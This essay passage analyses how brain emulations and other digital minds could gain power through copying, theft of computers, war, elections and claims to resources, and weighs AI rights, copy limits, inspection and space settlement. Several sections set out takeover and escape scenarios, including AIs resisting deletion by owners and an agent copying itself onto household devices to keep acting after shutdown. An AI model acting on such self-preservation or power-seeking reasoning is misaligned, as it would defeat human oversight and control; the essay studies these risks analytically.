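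How much it matters which person is chosen for emulation depends partly on how emulation arrives. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 simulated futures based on his own guesses about hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Scanning was the last obstacle in 8% of them, and he notes that such cases could lead people to use a few brains as templates for many emulations. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that the first person should be chosen with rigorous care because the emulation will keep that person's value system. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley lists, among other dangers, that a sociopath could gain power through emulation.

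Obedience is also different from respect for the law. An employer could choose someone who works hard and takes instructions but would refuse to commit a crime, and Shulman's tests could check for both obedience and lawfulness. Many employers would have no commercial reason to pay for lawfulness, so governments would probably have to require it, at least for guards and soldiers. Developers of designed AI can similarly train a system to obey its owner in everything or to refuse some orders.

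### First strikes and stolen computers

Emulation could also lead to war between human states, or between groups of emulations. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Eckersley warns that emulations with reason to fear each other may have an incentive to attack first, and that the attacks could escalate in unexpected ways. The fear would be reasonable if a small lead could quickly become decisive. Today, a billionaire who doubles her spending on an organisation also has to find and manage good people. An emulation could spend the money on copies that share its goal, and Eckersley suggests that 1,000 times the resources could mean 1,000 times the capacity. That estimate is probably too high because, as Hanson points out, shared values don't guarantee coordination.

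The first group to succeed with emulation might also win the race to develop AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that emulations would extend the group's lead and might let it develop AI with little interference from others. The group might work more carefully as a result, but its rivals would have a reason to stop it early.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. In Sandberg's simulations, when hardware arrives last, $1 million runs at most one emulation at human speed, so a state with $1 billion would start with no more than 1,000. When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, fast computers already exist. In many of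 those cases $1 million runs up to 1,000 emulations, but the less likely outcomes range from several billion to 10^16 or more, although Sandberg is unsure how plausible the most extreme ones are. A state with $1 billion could then start with a million emulations or far more, and its neighbours would have almost no warning.

Eckersley and Sandberg add, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this would increase the number of emulations at the start. A larger first generation would presumably leave each emulation with less power.

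On present hardware, a breakthrough in emulation would take effect gradually, but small designed AIs could immediately spread to many existing computers. The argument that sooner is safer is therefore much less reassuring for designed AI.

Computer security may matter even more than timing. A central question for Eckersley and Sandberg is whether owners can enforce property rights in CPU cycles, the basic steps of a computer's work. Emulation looks comparatively safe if they can, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal.

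Theft of computers matters because whoever controls a computer chooses what runs on it. An attacker who captures a data centre can delete the minds inside and load copies of his own, which can then help capture the next one, whereas an army that captures an enemy barracks doesn't gain the soldiers' loyalty. If a group that held 1% of the world's computers could double its share every day by theft, it would hold all of them within a week. In practice, owners would slow this by disconnecting machines and cutting off electricity, but even a much slower rate could overturn the balance of power between two states.

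The minds themselves would also be worth stealing. According to a summary of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, most emulations would fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets. A docile worker might especially attract thieves, since her copies could be just as obedient to a new owner.

Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing research methods openly would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they cannot. They tentatively favour open research because they see some arguments that good security is possible.

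Even with secure computers, leaders might have too little time to avoid a war. Emulated minds in military roles could shorten the time for decisions, make it harder to tell who was responsible for an action, and raise the risk of escalation (ORF, 2026). In the 15 minutes that a human president takes to consider a warning of attack, a mind running 1,000 times faster would experience more than ten days. It could use that time to check whether the warning was false, but if it feared that the enemy's fast minds were about to strike, it might act before the president decided.

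### Populations that a few bombs could destroy

Digital minds might be too vulnerable to risk a war. Hanson expects emulations to live in a few dense cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could then wipe out the population. Data centres also need cooling and steady power, and an enemy could cut the power lines without hitting the buildings. Humans are much harder to eliminate in these ways because they live almost everywhere and can survive for weeks without electricity.

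Backups make digital minds less likely to go extinct. A one-petabyte emulation fits on a few dozen large hard drives, which allies could hide in a mine. But a backup cannot fight or negotiate, and it stays inactive until someone runs it on a computer. A well-aimed attack on its computers could therefore end a digital population's power for years without permanently killing anyone.

If a single strike could disable a whole digital population, that weakness would give humans some protection in peacetime, especially while humans run the power stations. In a crisis, it could make war more likely, because the population's enemies would be tempted to strike and the digital minds would have a strong reason to act first. Spreading out would make them safer, so even digital minds that never wanted more territory might expand to defend themselves.

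### Conquest among biological humans

Humans have conquered each other without being able to copy themselves. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. The losing side was brave and had about twice as many soldiers, but the difference in technology was too great.

Faster growth can help one group overpower another as much as better weapons can. The population of the United States rose from about 4 million in 1790 to 63 million in 1890, through births and immigration. By then, only about 250,000 American Indians remained in the country, and they had lost most of their land through war, disease, forced treaties and sales under pressure. Throughout that century, American courts protected the property of most citizens quite well. This precedent counts against Hanson's hope that emulations would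 respect human property because they relied on the same legal system, since people can keep such a system for themselves while excluding others from it.

The American population took a century to double four times, which a digital population would do in four years if its hardware doubled every year. If two powers start out equal and grow at 3% and 1% a year, the faster one takes nearly 120 years to become ten times as large as the other. If the faster one instead doubles every year, it takes less than three and a half years.

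When a lead grows slowly, others have time to respond. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and about 50 years later Japan had industrialised and defeated Russia in a war. A country that faced a rival doubling every year could not wait 50 years. It would have to copy the rival's technology almost immediately, find allies or attack while it still could.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and considers whether advanced AI could provoke such a war. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. War might be less likely if policymakers dismissed the threat as science fiction, or if espionage or countermeasures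 removed the leader's advantage.

Robots without digital minds would bring many of the same dangers. A human government with self-building robot factories could double its industry as fast as a digital population could, and mindless robot soldiers would refuse orders even less often than docile emulations. The government's leaders would still be mortal, though, and would have to trust each other. A ruling group of copies could avoid some of the quarrels over succession that have brought down human dictatorships, because a recent backup of a dead ruler could take over.

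## Votes, moral claims and limits on copying

Digital minds could also gain power without weapons or great wealth if humans made them citizens and then lost elections to them. Every step could be lawful, and many humans might support it on principle.

### How a small minority could win elections

Suppose a country has 200 million human voters, a number that stays constant, and gives the vote to one million digital citizens who double every year. The digital citizens match the humans after

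log2(200) ≈ 7.6 doublings

or just under eight years. A human group that started at the same size and doubled every 20 years would need about 150 years. The outcome is the same, but if elections take place every four years, the old majority has one or two in which to respond to the digital citizens and nearly forty in which to respond to the human group.

If hardware grew by only 3% a year, however, the digital citizens would need about 180 years, longer than the human group.

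Digital citizens who vote together could decide elections long before they become a majority. If human voters split 51% to 49%, the margin is 4 million votes, and there would be 4 million digital citizens after only two years. But digital citizens who disagreed as much as humans do might never rule as a bloc, even with a large majority. Copies of one person would probably vote alike at first, and most digital minds would presumably agree about their own rights and the price of electricity.

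Copying also makes it possible to create voters for a particular election. If a mind with the computing needs of a human brain uses $1,000 of electricity a year, running 100,000 copies for one day would cost about $270,000, plus the rent for the chips. If the law required voters to have existed for a year, the electricity would cost $100 million, still affordable in a country whose presidential campaigns spend billions.

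Robots without aims can push down wages as effectively as digital minds can, but they can't vote. Humans might own machines as capable as any digital citizen and grow rich from them, yet still lose control of the government to digital voters. So gaining power through votes, unlike gaining it through the economy, requires digital minds and not just capable machines.

### Why humans might grant the rights

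Lucius Caviola, co-author of the expert survey on digital minds, argued in 2025 that humans might hand over power willingly. He distinguishes two kinds of digital mind. Willing servants are content to be property and don't mind being switched off. Self-determining minds want freedom, pay and legal rights, as an emulation of an ordinary person would.

Caviola gives several reasons why people might not limit themselves to building willing servants, even though that would seem safer. A lonely customer may feel that a companion is inauthentic if it cannot refuse him. A widow who wants a digital version of her husband would want it to object to being owned, as he would have. Other people may want to upload themselves, or may think it degrading to create a being that lacks self-respect. AI systems could also become self-determining by accident, if they need some independence to do their work well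 or if willing servants gradually change their minds.

Humans would then have to decide how to treat minds that asked for rights. Caviola notes that most people today doubt that even an emulation could be conscious, though opinion could change quickly. The experts he surveyed with Saad expected about a third of citizens to support civil rights for digital minds within a decade of the first one's creation. That would be too few to win a referendum, but a court might decide that an existing law covers some digital minds. Legislators might also grant them legal personhood for convenience, as they did for corporations. Such rights would be hard to take back once contracts and livelihoods depended on them.

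He is very unsure how likely any of this is. People may refuse to give votes to a population that can copy itself, because they can see the danger. They might find it harder to refuse smaller rights, such as a right to wages or a right not to be deleted, and the holders of those rights could then use their money and long lives to campaign for the vote.

### Minds with stronger claims than humans

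If digital minds matter morally, some of them could have stronger claims to resources than any human. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being.

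If digital minds need few resources to live, that alone is enough to give them such a claim. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. In a shortage, anyone who valued each year of life equally would have to give the energy to the digital minds.

Digital minds might also be much happier than humans. Evolution limited our pleasures, so we enjoy food less as we get full and grow bored with most other rewards. It may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Engineers could design digital minds that don't get bored, and perhaps give them pleasures as intense as the worst pain.

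Some philosophers think well-being consists in getting what one wants. On that view, engineers could create a mind that is very easy to satisfy, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Many people would say a desire that trivial doesn't count toward well-being, but a mind could instead want friendship and achievement, and find both in virtual reality with few resources. It is harder to define what it would mean for a mind's desires to be stronger than a human's, because the standard mathematics of preference only lets us compare desires within a single agent.

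The minds that produce the most well-being from a given amount of resources may not be human-sized, and Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if they were. If well-being rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the same resources would do the most good spread across vast numbers of tiny minds. If it rises faster, a few giant minds would be better.

These arguments rest on different theories of well-being, so the problem for humans could remain even if some of them fail. But they all assume that digital minds have well-being, and nobody has a reliable way to check. A company that wanted subsidies could build a system that claims enormous happiness and need, whether or not it feels anything.

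### Which moral theories the argument affects

A simple utilitarian would conclude that humans should give all their resources to existing super-beneficiaries and, once no longer useful, die out. Most other moral theories are less extreme. Rights-based theories usually let people keep what they own, and often forbid anyone to take it for the benefit of others. Contractarian theories, which derive morality from terms the parties would accept, can give more to those with more bargaining power, so they protect humans mainly while humans are strong.

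Some people think we have duties only to people who exist, and no reason to create new people just because they would be happy. They could object to creating super-beneficiaries that would harm existing humans. But that objection no longer applies once the super-beneficiaries exist, because we then have duties to them too.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary political principles are enough to cause trouble, even without utilitarianism. A government that spends $2.4 trillion a year on a basic income could pay $12,000 to each of 200 million humans. If it split the same budget equally among those humans and one million digital citizens who doubled in number every year, the payment would fall to about $5,300 after eight years and about $560 after twelve. A human could not live on $560 a year, though a digital mind might.

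Economic growth could delay this for a long time. If the budget doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's growth model, the payment would rise above $200,000 and not fall below $12,000 again for about 23 years. It would still fall eventually, because the number of claimants grows faster than the budget.

Paying people according to need would not protect humans either. The money that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year, so an official who wanted to do the most good would pay the digital mind.

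### Shares, votes and permits

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves, because a digital economy would be so rich.

How generous this compromise is depends on how far the economy has expanded. A 0.01% share of the Sun's total output would give humans almost two billion times the energy they use today. But 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 1.7 × 10^13 watts, slightly less than humanity uses now. The compromise is therefore attractive only if digital minds first settle space.

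The later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively considers a much larger share for humans, such as 10% of all accessible resources. Bostrom and Shulman also want superintelligent digital minds to exist and thrive, so they don't propose a permanent ban.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest basing rules for digital minds' votes and reproduction on what we would accept for humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child or by issuing a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share one vote with all their duplicates. Applying the same rules to digital minds would therefore not be prejudice against minds made of silicon.

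Making copies share their original's vote would solve the problem in the voting example. A million digital citizens and all their copies would still have a million votes between them, or about 0.5% of the total, after any number of doublings. But a copy who had lived apart from the original for fifty subjective years would reasonably want a vote of her own. A company could also easily get around the rule by training a million slightly different minds, none of them a copy of another. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

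Another suggestion is to limit the political power of illegally made copies. This would remove one motive for making them, but it would punish the copies for what their maker did.

Another option is to design digital minds that want to protect humans and give these minds a majority. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with parents teaching children to respect their elders, but admit that choosing a mind's desires before it exists is more troubling. Programmers have to give a designed AI some desires, so choosing them is easier to defend than editing a child's genes. An emulation already has a human's desires, so this defence would not apply to changing them.

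### Would digital minds with human values keep humans?

Caviola argues that humans might not be safe even if digital minds shared human values exactly. He imagines a group of humans who would need a trillion dollars in total to live good lives. We would help them up to a point, but many people might think it best to let the group die out humanely and spend the money on others. Digital minds could come to see biological humans the same way.

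I think this overstates how much ordinary people care about efficiency. Rich countries spend heavily on their own elderly and give well under 1% of national income to poor foreigners, though the money spent on the elderly would often save far more lives abroad. A digital population with ordinary human values might therefore keep supporting humans it regarded as family, however expensive they were. If it regarded humans as foreigners, it would more likely neglect them than phase them out for the greater good.

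Caviola gives several reasons to expect better treatment of humans. If supporting all humans took less than 0.00001% of the digital population's resources, getting rid of humans would hardly be worth the trouble. Humans and digital minds also need partly different things. Digital minds might care for humans as ancestors, or preserve them as we preserve rare species. They might also respect established law, much as many countries have kept their monarchs long after the monarchs lost the power to force them to.

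He also suggests separate jurisdictions, with humans governing the Earth and self-determining digital minds governing the rest of the accessible universe. A digital engineer could visit the Earth and work there but, like a foreign worker today, could not vote in its elections. This would solve the voting problem completely, because the number of digital citizens living elsewhere wouldn't affect elections on Earth. Humans could still own machines that have no moral status.

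The arrangement would last only as long as the stronger side respected it. Caviola compares it to the United States leaving Canada alone, but the United States also broke many of its treaties with American Indian nations. He accepts that digital minds might feel justified in intervening if humans used the Earth's resources extremely wastefully. The plan also depends on digital minds living mostly in space, but the first ones would run in data centres on Earth, and their claims to votes would arise there first.

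### Economic rights as a way to avoid war

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans would be safer if capable AIs had the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Under present law, an AI is property and its owner may delete it at any time. They argue that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist before it is deleted, and that humans who expect resistance have a reason to act first.

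They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The numbers are invented payoffs for each side.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides would prefer a payoff of 3,000 to one of 1,000, but neither can trust the other to hold back. A contract not to attack wouldn't prevent this, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also think a simple right not to be deleted would do little, because humans could withdraw it whenever it became inconvenient.

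Small trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time, are different because courts can enforce them. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades both sides have gained more than 5,000, which is more than they would have gained from a successful attack. Rights also give AIs something to lose, such as property that a court can take through fines. A court can do little to deter an AI that expects to be deleted anyway.

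The model leaves out that people value future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean more trades, but that is true only if both sides are patient. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that limit equals a discount rate of about 24% a year. With one trade a month, it is only 0.7% a year, and most human investors discount future gains more than that.

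### What happens when the holders of rights multiply

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce. They expect that AIs that could copy themselves without oversight would soon outnumber humans, coordinate with their copies and lose their reasons to remain peaceful. They also oppose giving AIs rights to self-improvement and broad privacy, but leave open whether AIs should have the right to vote.

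Another of their examples shows why copying matters. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would take the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from a war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. If the AIs copy themselves until they have a 95% chance of winning, they can expect 76% from a war and humans only 4%. A peaceful division is still possible, but humans would get at most 24%.

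Humans who saw this coming would do better to attack while the odds were even. But if trade had doubled total resources by the time the odds shifted, 24% would be worth 48% of the original total, and humans would do better by keeping the peace. So for growth to remove the incentive to attack in this example, the economy would have to grow quickly compared with the AIs' military advantage.

Copying could also reduce what AIs gain from trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which would let an AI gain by hiring humans for its least valuable work. This trade can last if AIs are short of chips, which humans don't need to survive. If AIs are short of energy, they would prefer not to use any to keep humans alive. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *AI Rights for Human Safety* objected that AIs cost almost nothing to duplicate, so specialised AIs would soon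 take over every task except some human entertainment.

The reader's objection is only partly right, because every copy needs hardware. If AIs multiply until they run out of chips, the shortage leaves room for human work. But humans might earn very little from that work, and AIs would then lose very little by ending the trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, but neither group could multiply a thousandfold in ten years, as AIs might.

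The case for economic rights therefore depends heavily on a limit on copying. In practice, it is hard to give an AI economic rights without also giving it the means to copy itself, since an AI with money could rent computers and pay somebody to start copies on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving each AI an inalienable right to own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and the computing power it needs to exist, which would make the problem worse. If that right extended to copies, every new copy would have its own claim to hardware.

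### Limits on births

Governments have tried to limit human reproduction, with mixed results. China's one-child policy lasted from 1980 to 2015. Officials fined parents, and in 1983, at the campaign's height, they oversaw about 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Parents still hid children, and in 2015 the government said that about 13 million people had no household registration, many because their parents had broken the birth rules.

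It is unclear how much difference China's one-child policy made. Chinese women had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, before the policy began, though an earlier campaign had pressed them to marry later and have fewer children. When the government lifted the limit, births rose briefly and then fell. India sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, many under pressure, and voters removed the government in 1977.

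These cases show that a determined state can suppress births, but only by controlling people's bodies, and that voters may end such a policy. They also show that a state that limits births falls behind its rivals slowly. India's population did not overtake China's until 2023, more than forty years after the one-child policy began.

### Limits on copies

A limit on copying could be much less cruel than a limit on births. Digital minds don't become pregnant, so enforcing a quota wouldn't require operating on anyone. Regulators could ration computers instead. They could also ignore stored copies, since a copy uses no computing power and can't vote until somebody runs it.

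If somebody ran an illegal copy, the state could save it and switch it off until a permit became available, which is impossible with a human child. Whether switching the copy off would be humane depends partly on whether it regards storage as sleep or imprisonment.

Recent papers describe detailed rules for copying AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each copy of an agent when it is made, under a policy that states whether and how often the agent may replicate. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports a clause drafted by AI agents that would let an agent use at most 2% of its computing power each day to copy itself. Copying a file takes very little computation, so 2% might allow many copies. The clause also requires approval from 70% of designated "resource-stewards" for anything beyond routine maintenance, and this requirement would probably limit copying more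 than the 2% cap.

Quotas on running minds make more sense than quotas on copying, because running minds need hardware, which is much easier to count. A few companies design most advanced AI chips, and large data centres use as much electricity as towns. How well such a limit would work depends on how much computing one mind needs. The table shows how many minds somebody could hide in a room with 100 leading AI chips, if each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second.

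| What one mind needs | FLOP/s | Minds at human speed in the room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As much as a small language model | 1.4 × 10^12 | about 70,000 |
| As much as a human brain, on Carlsmith's estimate | 10^15 | 100 |
| As much as a detailed emulation | 10^19 | none; one could run at 1% of human speed |

Hiding a large population of emulations would be very difficult, but a single room could hold as many small designed AIs as a town has people. Better software would make digital minds easier to hide every year, even if inspectors knew where every chip was.

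An AI might also spread to computers that nobody thought to inspect. *Law at the Speed of AI* considers an agent that copies itself onto household devices and keeps acting after its owner shuts down the original. A register would show who was responsible for the original but not where the copies had gone.

Bostrom and Shulman think governments will need to be able to see what happens on any hardware capable of running a mind, including private computers. This is partly to protect the minds, since an owner could imprison or torture someone inside a machine without anyone outside knowing. They suggest a digital inspector that reports only crimes and, like the treaty inspectors Shulman describes, forgets the rest. Its code could be public so anyone could check what it did. They also warn that encryption could make some activities easier to hide.

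Punishing violations would also be difficult. Salib and Goldstein would set the penalty according to how much power an AI stood to gain by breaking the rule, because doing so might cause no immediate harm. This could deter an AI that cares about its own property, but not members of a superorganism, who would accept deletion for a shared aim. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest penalising the group's aims or the people who created it. Such a group could also operate in several countries and survive a crackdown in any one of them.

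### Whether only a world government could hold the limit

A country that limited copying would be at a disadvantage if its rivals did not. Suppose two countries start with equal digital populations, and one caps growth at 10% a year while the other lets its population double every year. After ten years the second population is almost 400 times as large as the first. A government that limited copying might have only a year or two to see that it was falling behind and change its policy, whereas a government that limits births has decades.

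Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that only a singleton, a single highest authority, could reliably control this kind of competition. If several powers compete with no authority above them, those that devote the most resources to growth gain influence at the expense of those that protect something else. A singleton could tax or forbid rapid growth without being overtaken by a rival. It could be a democracy or a dictatorship, so the benefit depends on who controls it and whether anyone can remove them.

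A treaty might work without a full world government. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two rivals build or inspect together and then trust to enforce an agreement. One side might hide a flaw in the bot, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest the less skilled side should design it and the more skilled side should check it. This works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough bot.

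Nuclear weapons offer some evidence that limits can hold without a singleton. Only nine states have them, more than eighty years after the first test. But a state that broke a copying treaty could outgrow all the others, which a tenth nuclear state would not automatically do. That state would need chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, currently sells the machines that print the most advanced ones. A few governments could therefore make a copying limit hard to evade for now. Their control would weaken once other states, or digital minds themselves, could build the whole supply chain.

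### Control and slavery

Hanson objects to strict control of digital minds on moral grounds. Parents teach their children, but each generation is then free to change its culture. He thinks people who want digital minds to stay obedient to biological humans and never depart from human culture are proposing something very like slavery. He also believes their descendants can thrive only if they are free to compete and change.

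Hanson's objection is strongest against rules that make digital minds property or fix their values forever, and weaker against a limit on their numbers. A free person can live under a law that restricts how many copies she makes, particularly if the same law would apply to a human who could copy himself. Bostrom and Shulman oppose several practices that Hanson would also call slavery, including making an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it. They add that consent isn't always enough, because an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited class.

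But a fair limit on copying could become unfair if digital minds had no say in it. If only humans could vote, they might set the limit to suit their own businesses, allowing a million copies of a docile worker but none of a digital politician. If digital minds could also vote, they might raise the limit, and a larger digital population could then raise it again. A constitution could require separate majorities of humans and digital minds for any change, which would let each group block the other as long as both obeyed it.

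## Settlement beyond Earth

A limit on copying works only where somebody can enforce it. A group that disliked the limit could leave the solar system and multiply elsewhere. Almost all the energy and matter that any population could ever use is outside the solar system.

### What a settler has to carry

Human travellers have to carry the supplies and protection that the Earth normally provides. Each person uses about 5 kilograms of oxygen, food and water a day. At 1% of the speed of light, the nearest star is more than 400 years away, so supporting one person at a time, generation after generation, would take over 700 tons of supplies. Recycling would save most of this, but the crew would also need shielding from cosmic rays. On Earth, the atmosphere provides about 10 tons of shielding per square metre. Giving a spherical cabin 10 metres across half as much per square metre would take nearly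 1,600 tons.

A digital mind can travel as stored data. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of travel between galaxies, describes a hypothetical diamond that stores information in two kinds of carbon atom. One gram would hold 5 × 10^22 bits, or about six million emulations at a petabyte each. DNA, which researchers have already used for storage, would hold about 100,000 emulations per gram.

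The data would be useless without a machine at the destination that could turn rock and sunlight into computers. A von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg think the self-copying part, the replicator, would weigh at most 500 tons. That figure comes from a very cautious 1980 design that needed 500 years to copy itself. Their main estimate is 30 grams, and they cite the example of a one-gram acorn, which uses sunlight to build an oak that makes more acorns. But an acorn starts in soil and air that suit it, while the replicator would start on a bare asteroid. Nobody knows how to build a replicator of either size, and the 30-gram estimate is far more optimistic.

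A ship with human couples, life support and a factory would also count as a von Neumann probe, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect it to weigh thousands of tons. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) puts the energy needed to bring a probe to 1% of light speed at 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about half a day's output from a large power station. That figure implies a probe of 10 kilograms. A 5,000-ton ship would need 500,000 times as much, or about two weeks of humanity's present energy use. That is a lot of energy, but a civilisation that has begun to collect sunlight in space could plausibly supply it.

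Humans could also avoid most of the weight by sending information. A human genome takes up about a gigabyte. Machines could build a habitat, make embryos from stored genomes, grow them in artificial wombs and raise the first children. The people who paid for the voyage would never reach the new star, but other humans would live there.

### Speed and energy

Weight matters much more at high speeds, because a ship has to carry the fuel it will use to stop. The rocket equation gives

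launch mass = payload × e^(artanh(v/c) / k)

where v is the cruising speed, c is the speed of light and k is a measure of how fast the rocket's exhaust leaves it. At low speeds, artanh(v/c) is almost the same as v/c. For the fission rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, k is about 0.04. Fuel then adds only 29% to the payload at 1% of light speed, but at half the speed of light the launch mass is a million times the payload. A 30-gram replicator would need a 31-ton probe, and a 5,000-ton crewed ship would need about 5 billion tons of fuel.

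Solar-powered launchers could fire the probes, which would then need no fuel to speed up. The table shows Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations for sending probes to every galaxy in reach. The last two columns show how long collectors around the Sun would take to gather the energy if they captured a third of its output and the launchers wasted half of the captured energy.

| Rocket for braking | Launch mass with 30-gram replicator | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Time, 30-gram replicator | Time, 500-ton replicator |
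| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes in the last row would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

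Building the collectors would take longer than the launch. Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart to make them. One square kilometre of solar panels on its surface would power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where other machines would turn it into more collectors. The new collectors would beam energy back to the mines. If each batch of material took five years to process, the whole planet would be dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

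Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, even a tiny grain could destroy a probe. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to be sent to the most distant galaxies for one to be expected to arrive, and they round this up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dangerous dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. The settlement of nearby stars looks like a much safer prediction than the settlement of four billion galaxies.

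### Why exponential growth has to stop

After t years, settlers who leave the Sun can have reached at most a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

A population spreading at a constant speed reaches a thousand times the volume in ten times as many years. Exponential growth, however slow, eventually overtakes this cubic growth. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year for our neighbourhood, which gives about 0.017 × t³ stars within t light-years. The next table shows how much longer exponential growth could continue after a population had used all the Sun's energy.

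| Growth in energy use | Years to use the Sun's whole output | Further years before growth outruns light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year | 3,100 | about 1,900 |
| Doubling every 20 years | 880 | about 400 |
| Doubling every year | 44 | none |

A population that doubled every year would need the output of 18 suns by the time its fastest possible ship reached the nearest star. The other figures are based on the generous assumptions that every star is as bright as the Sun and that settlers could use its full output as soon as light could reach it.

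Afterwards, growth keeps slowing. A sphere whose radius increases at a constant speed grows in volume at a rate of 3/t a year after t years, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. Hanson (2009) argues in *Limits to growth* that within the next million years economic growth must therefore fall below the rate at which populations can grow. From then on, resources per individual will shrink unless somebody limits births or copies.

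Fast reproduction matters much less over astronomical distances, because even humans, doubling every 20 years, would fill each new star system long before they ran out of time, and would then have to wait for the next ship to arrive. According to Sandberg, the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond about 15 billion light-years permanently out of reach. If biological humans set out 3,000 years later than digital minds would have, they would lose less than a millionth of the reachable volume, unless someone else had already taken it.

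### Hanson's model of the frontier

Robin Hanson's worry is about the kind of settler who would get there first. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers as seeds that land at "oases", such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. On average, a colony has

G = R / (C × A)

descendant colonies, if every target is empty. R is the resources the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. If a colony grows for s years and its seeds then travel a distance x at speed v, its lineage advances at an average speed of

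w = x / (s + x/v)

The lineage at the very front of the wave will be the one that maximizes w while keeping G at 1 or above, because a lineage with G above 1 could use the surplus to make its seeds faster or launch them sooner.

Suppose two lineages spread in steps of 10 light-years, and each colony grows for 50 years before launching seeds. In the patient lineage, each colony launches 100 seeds at 10% of light speed, and ten survive. In the hasty lineage, each colony uses the same resources to launch ten seeds at 20% of light speed, and one survives. The patient lineage multiplies tenfold every 150 years, while the hasty one doesn't multiply at all. But after 30,000 years the hasty lineage has travelled 3,000 light-years and the patient one only 2,000, so any colonies between those distances belong to the hasty lineage.

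To reach this result, Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps them. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that settlers want different things and are free to pursue them, and that the process lasts for enough generations that only the fastest strategies remain at the front.

Under these assumptions, frontier settlers put almost all their resources into travel. Toughness is especially valuable because, if one seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the danger per light-year raises that to one in a million. Settlers who fall behind try to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He suggests that such a wave could already have passed through our part of the galaxy, with the Sun one of the few places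 it left untouched.

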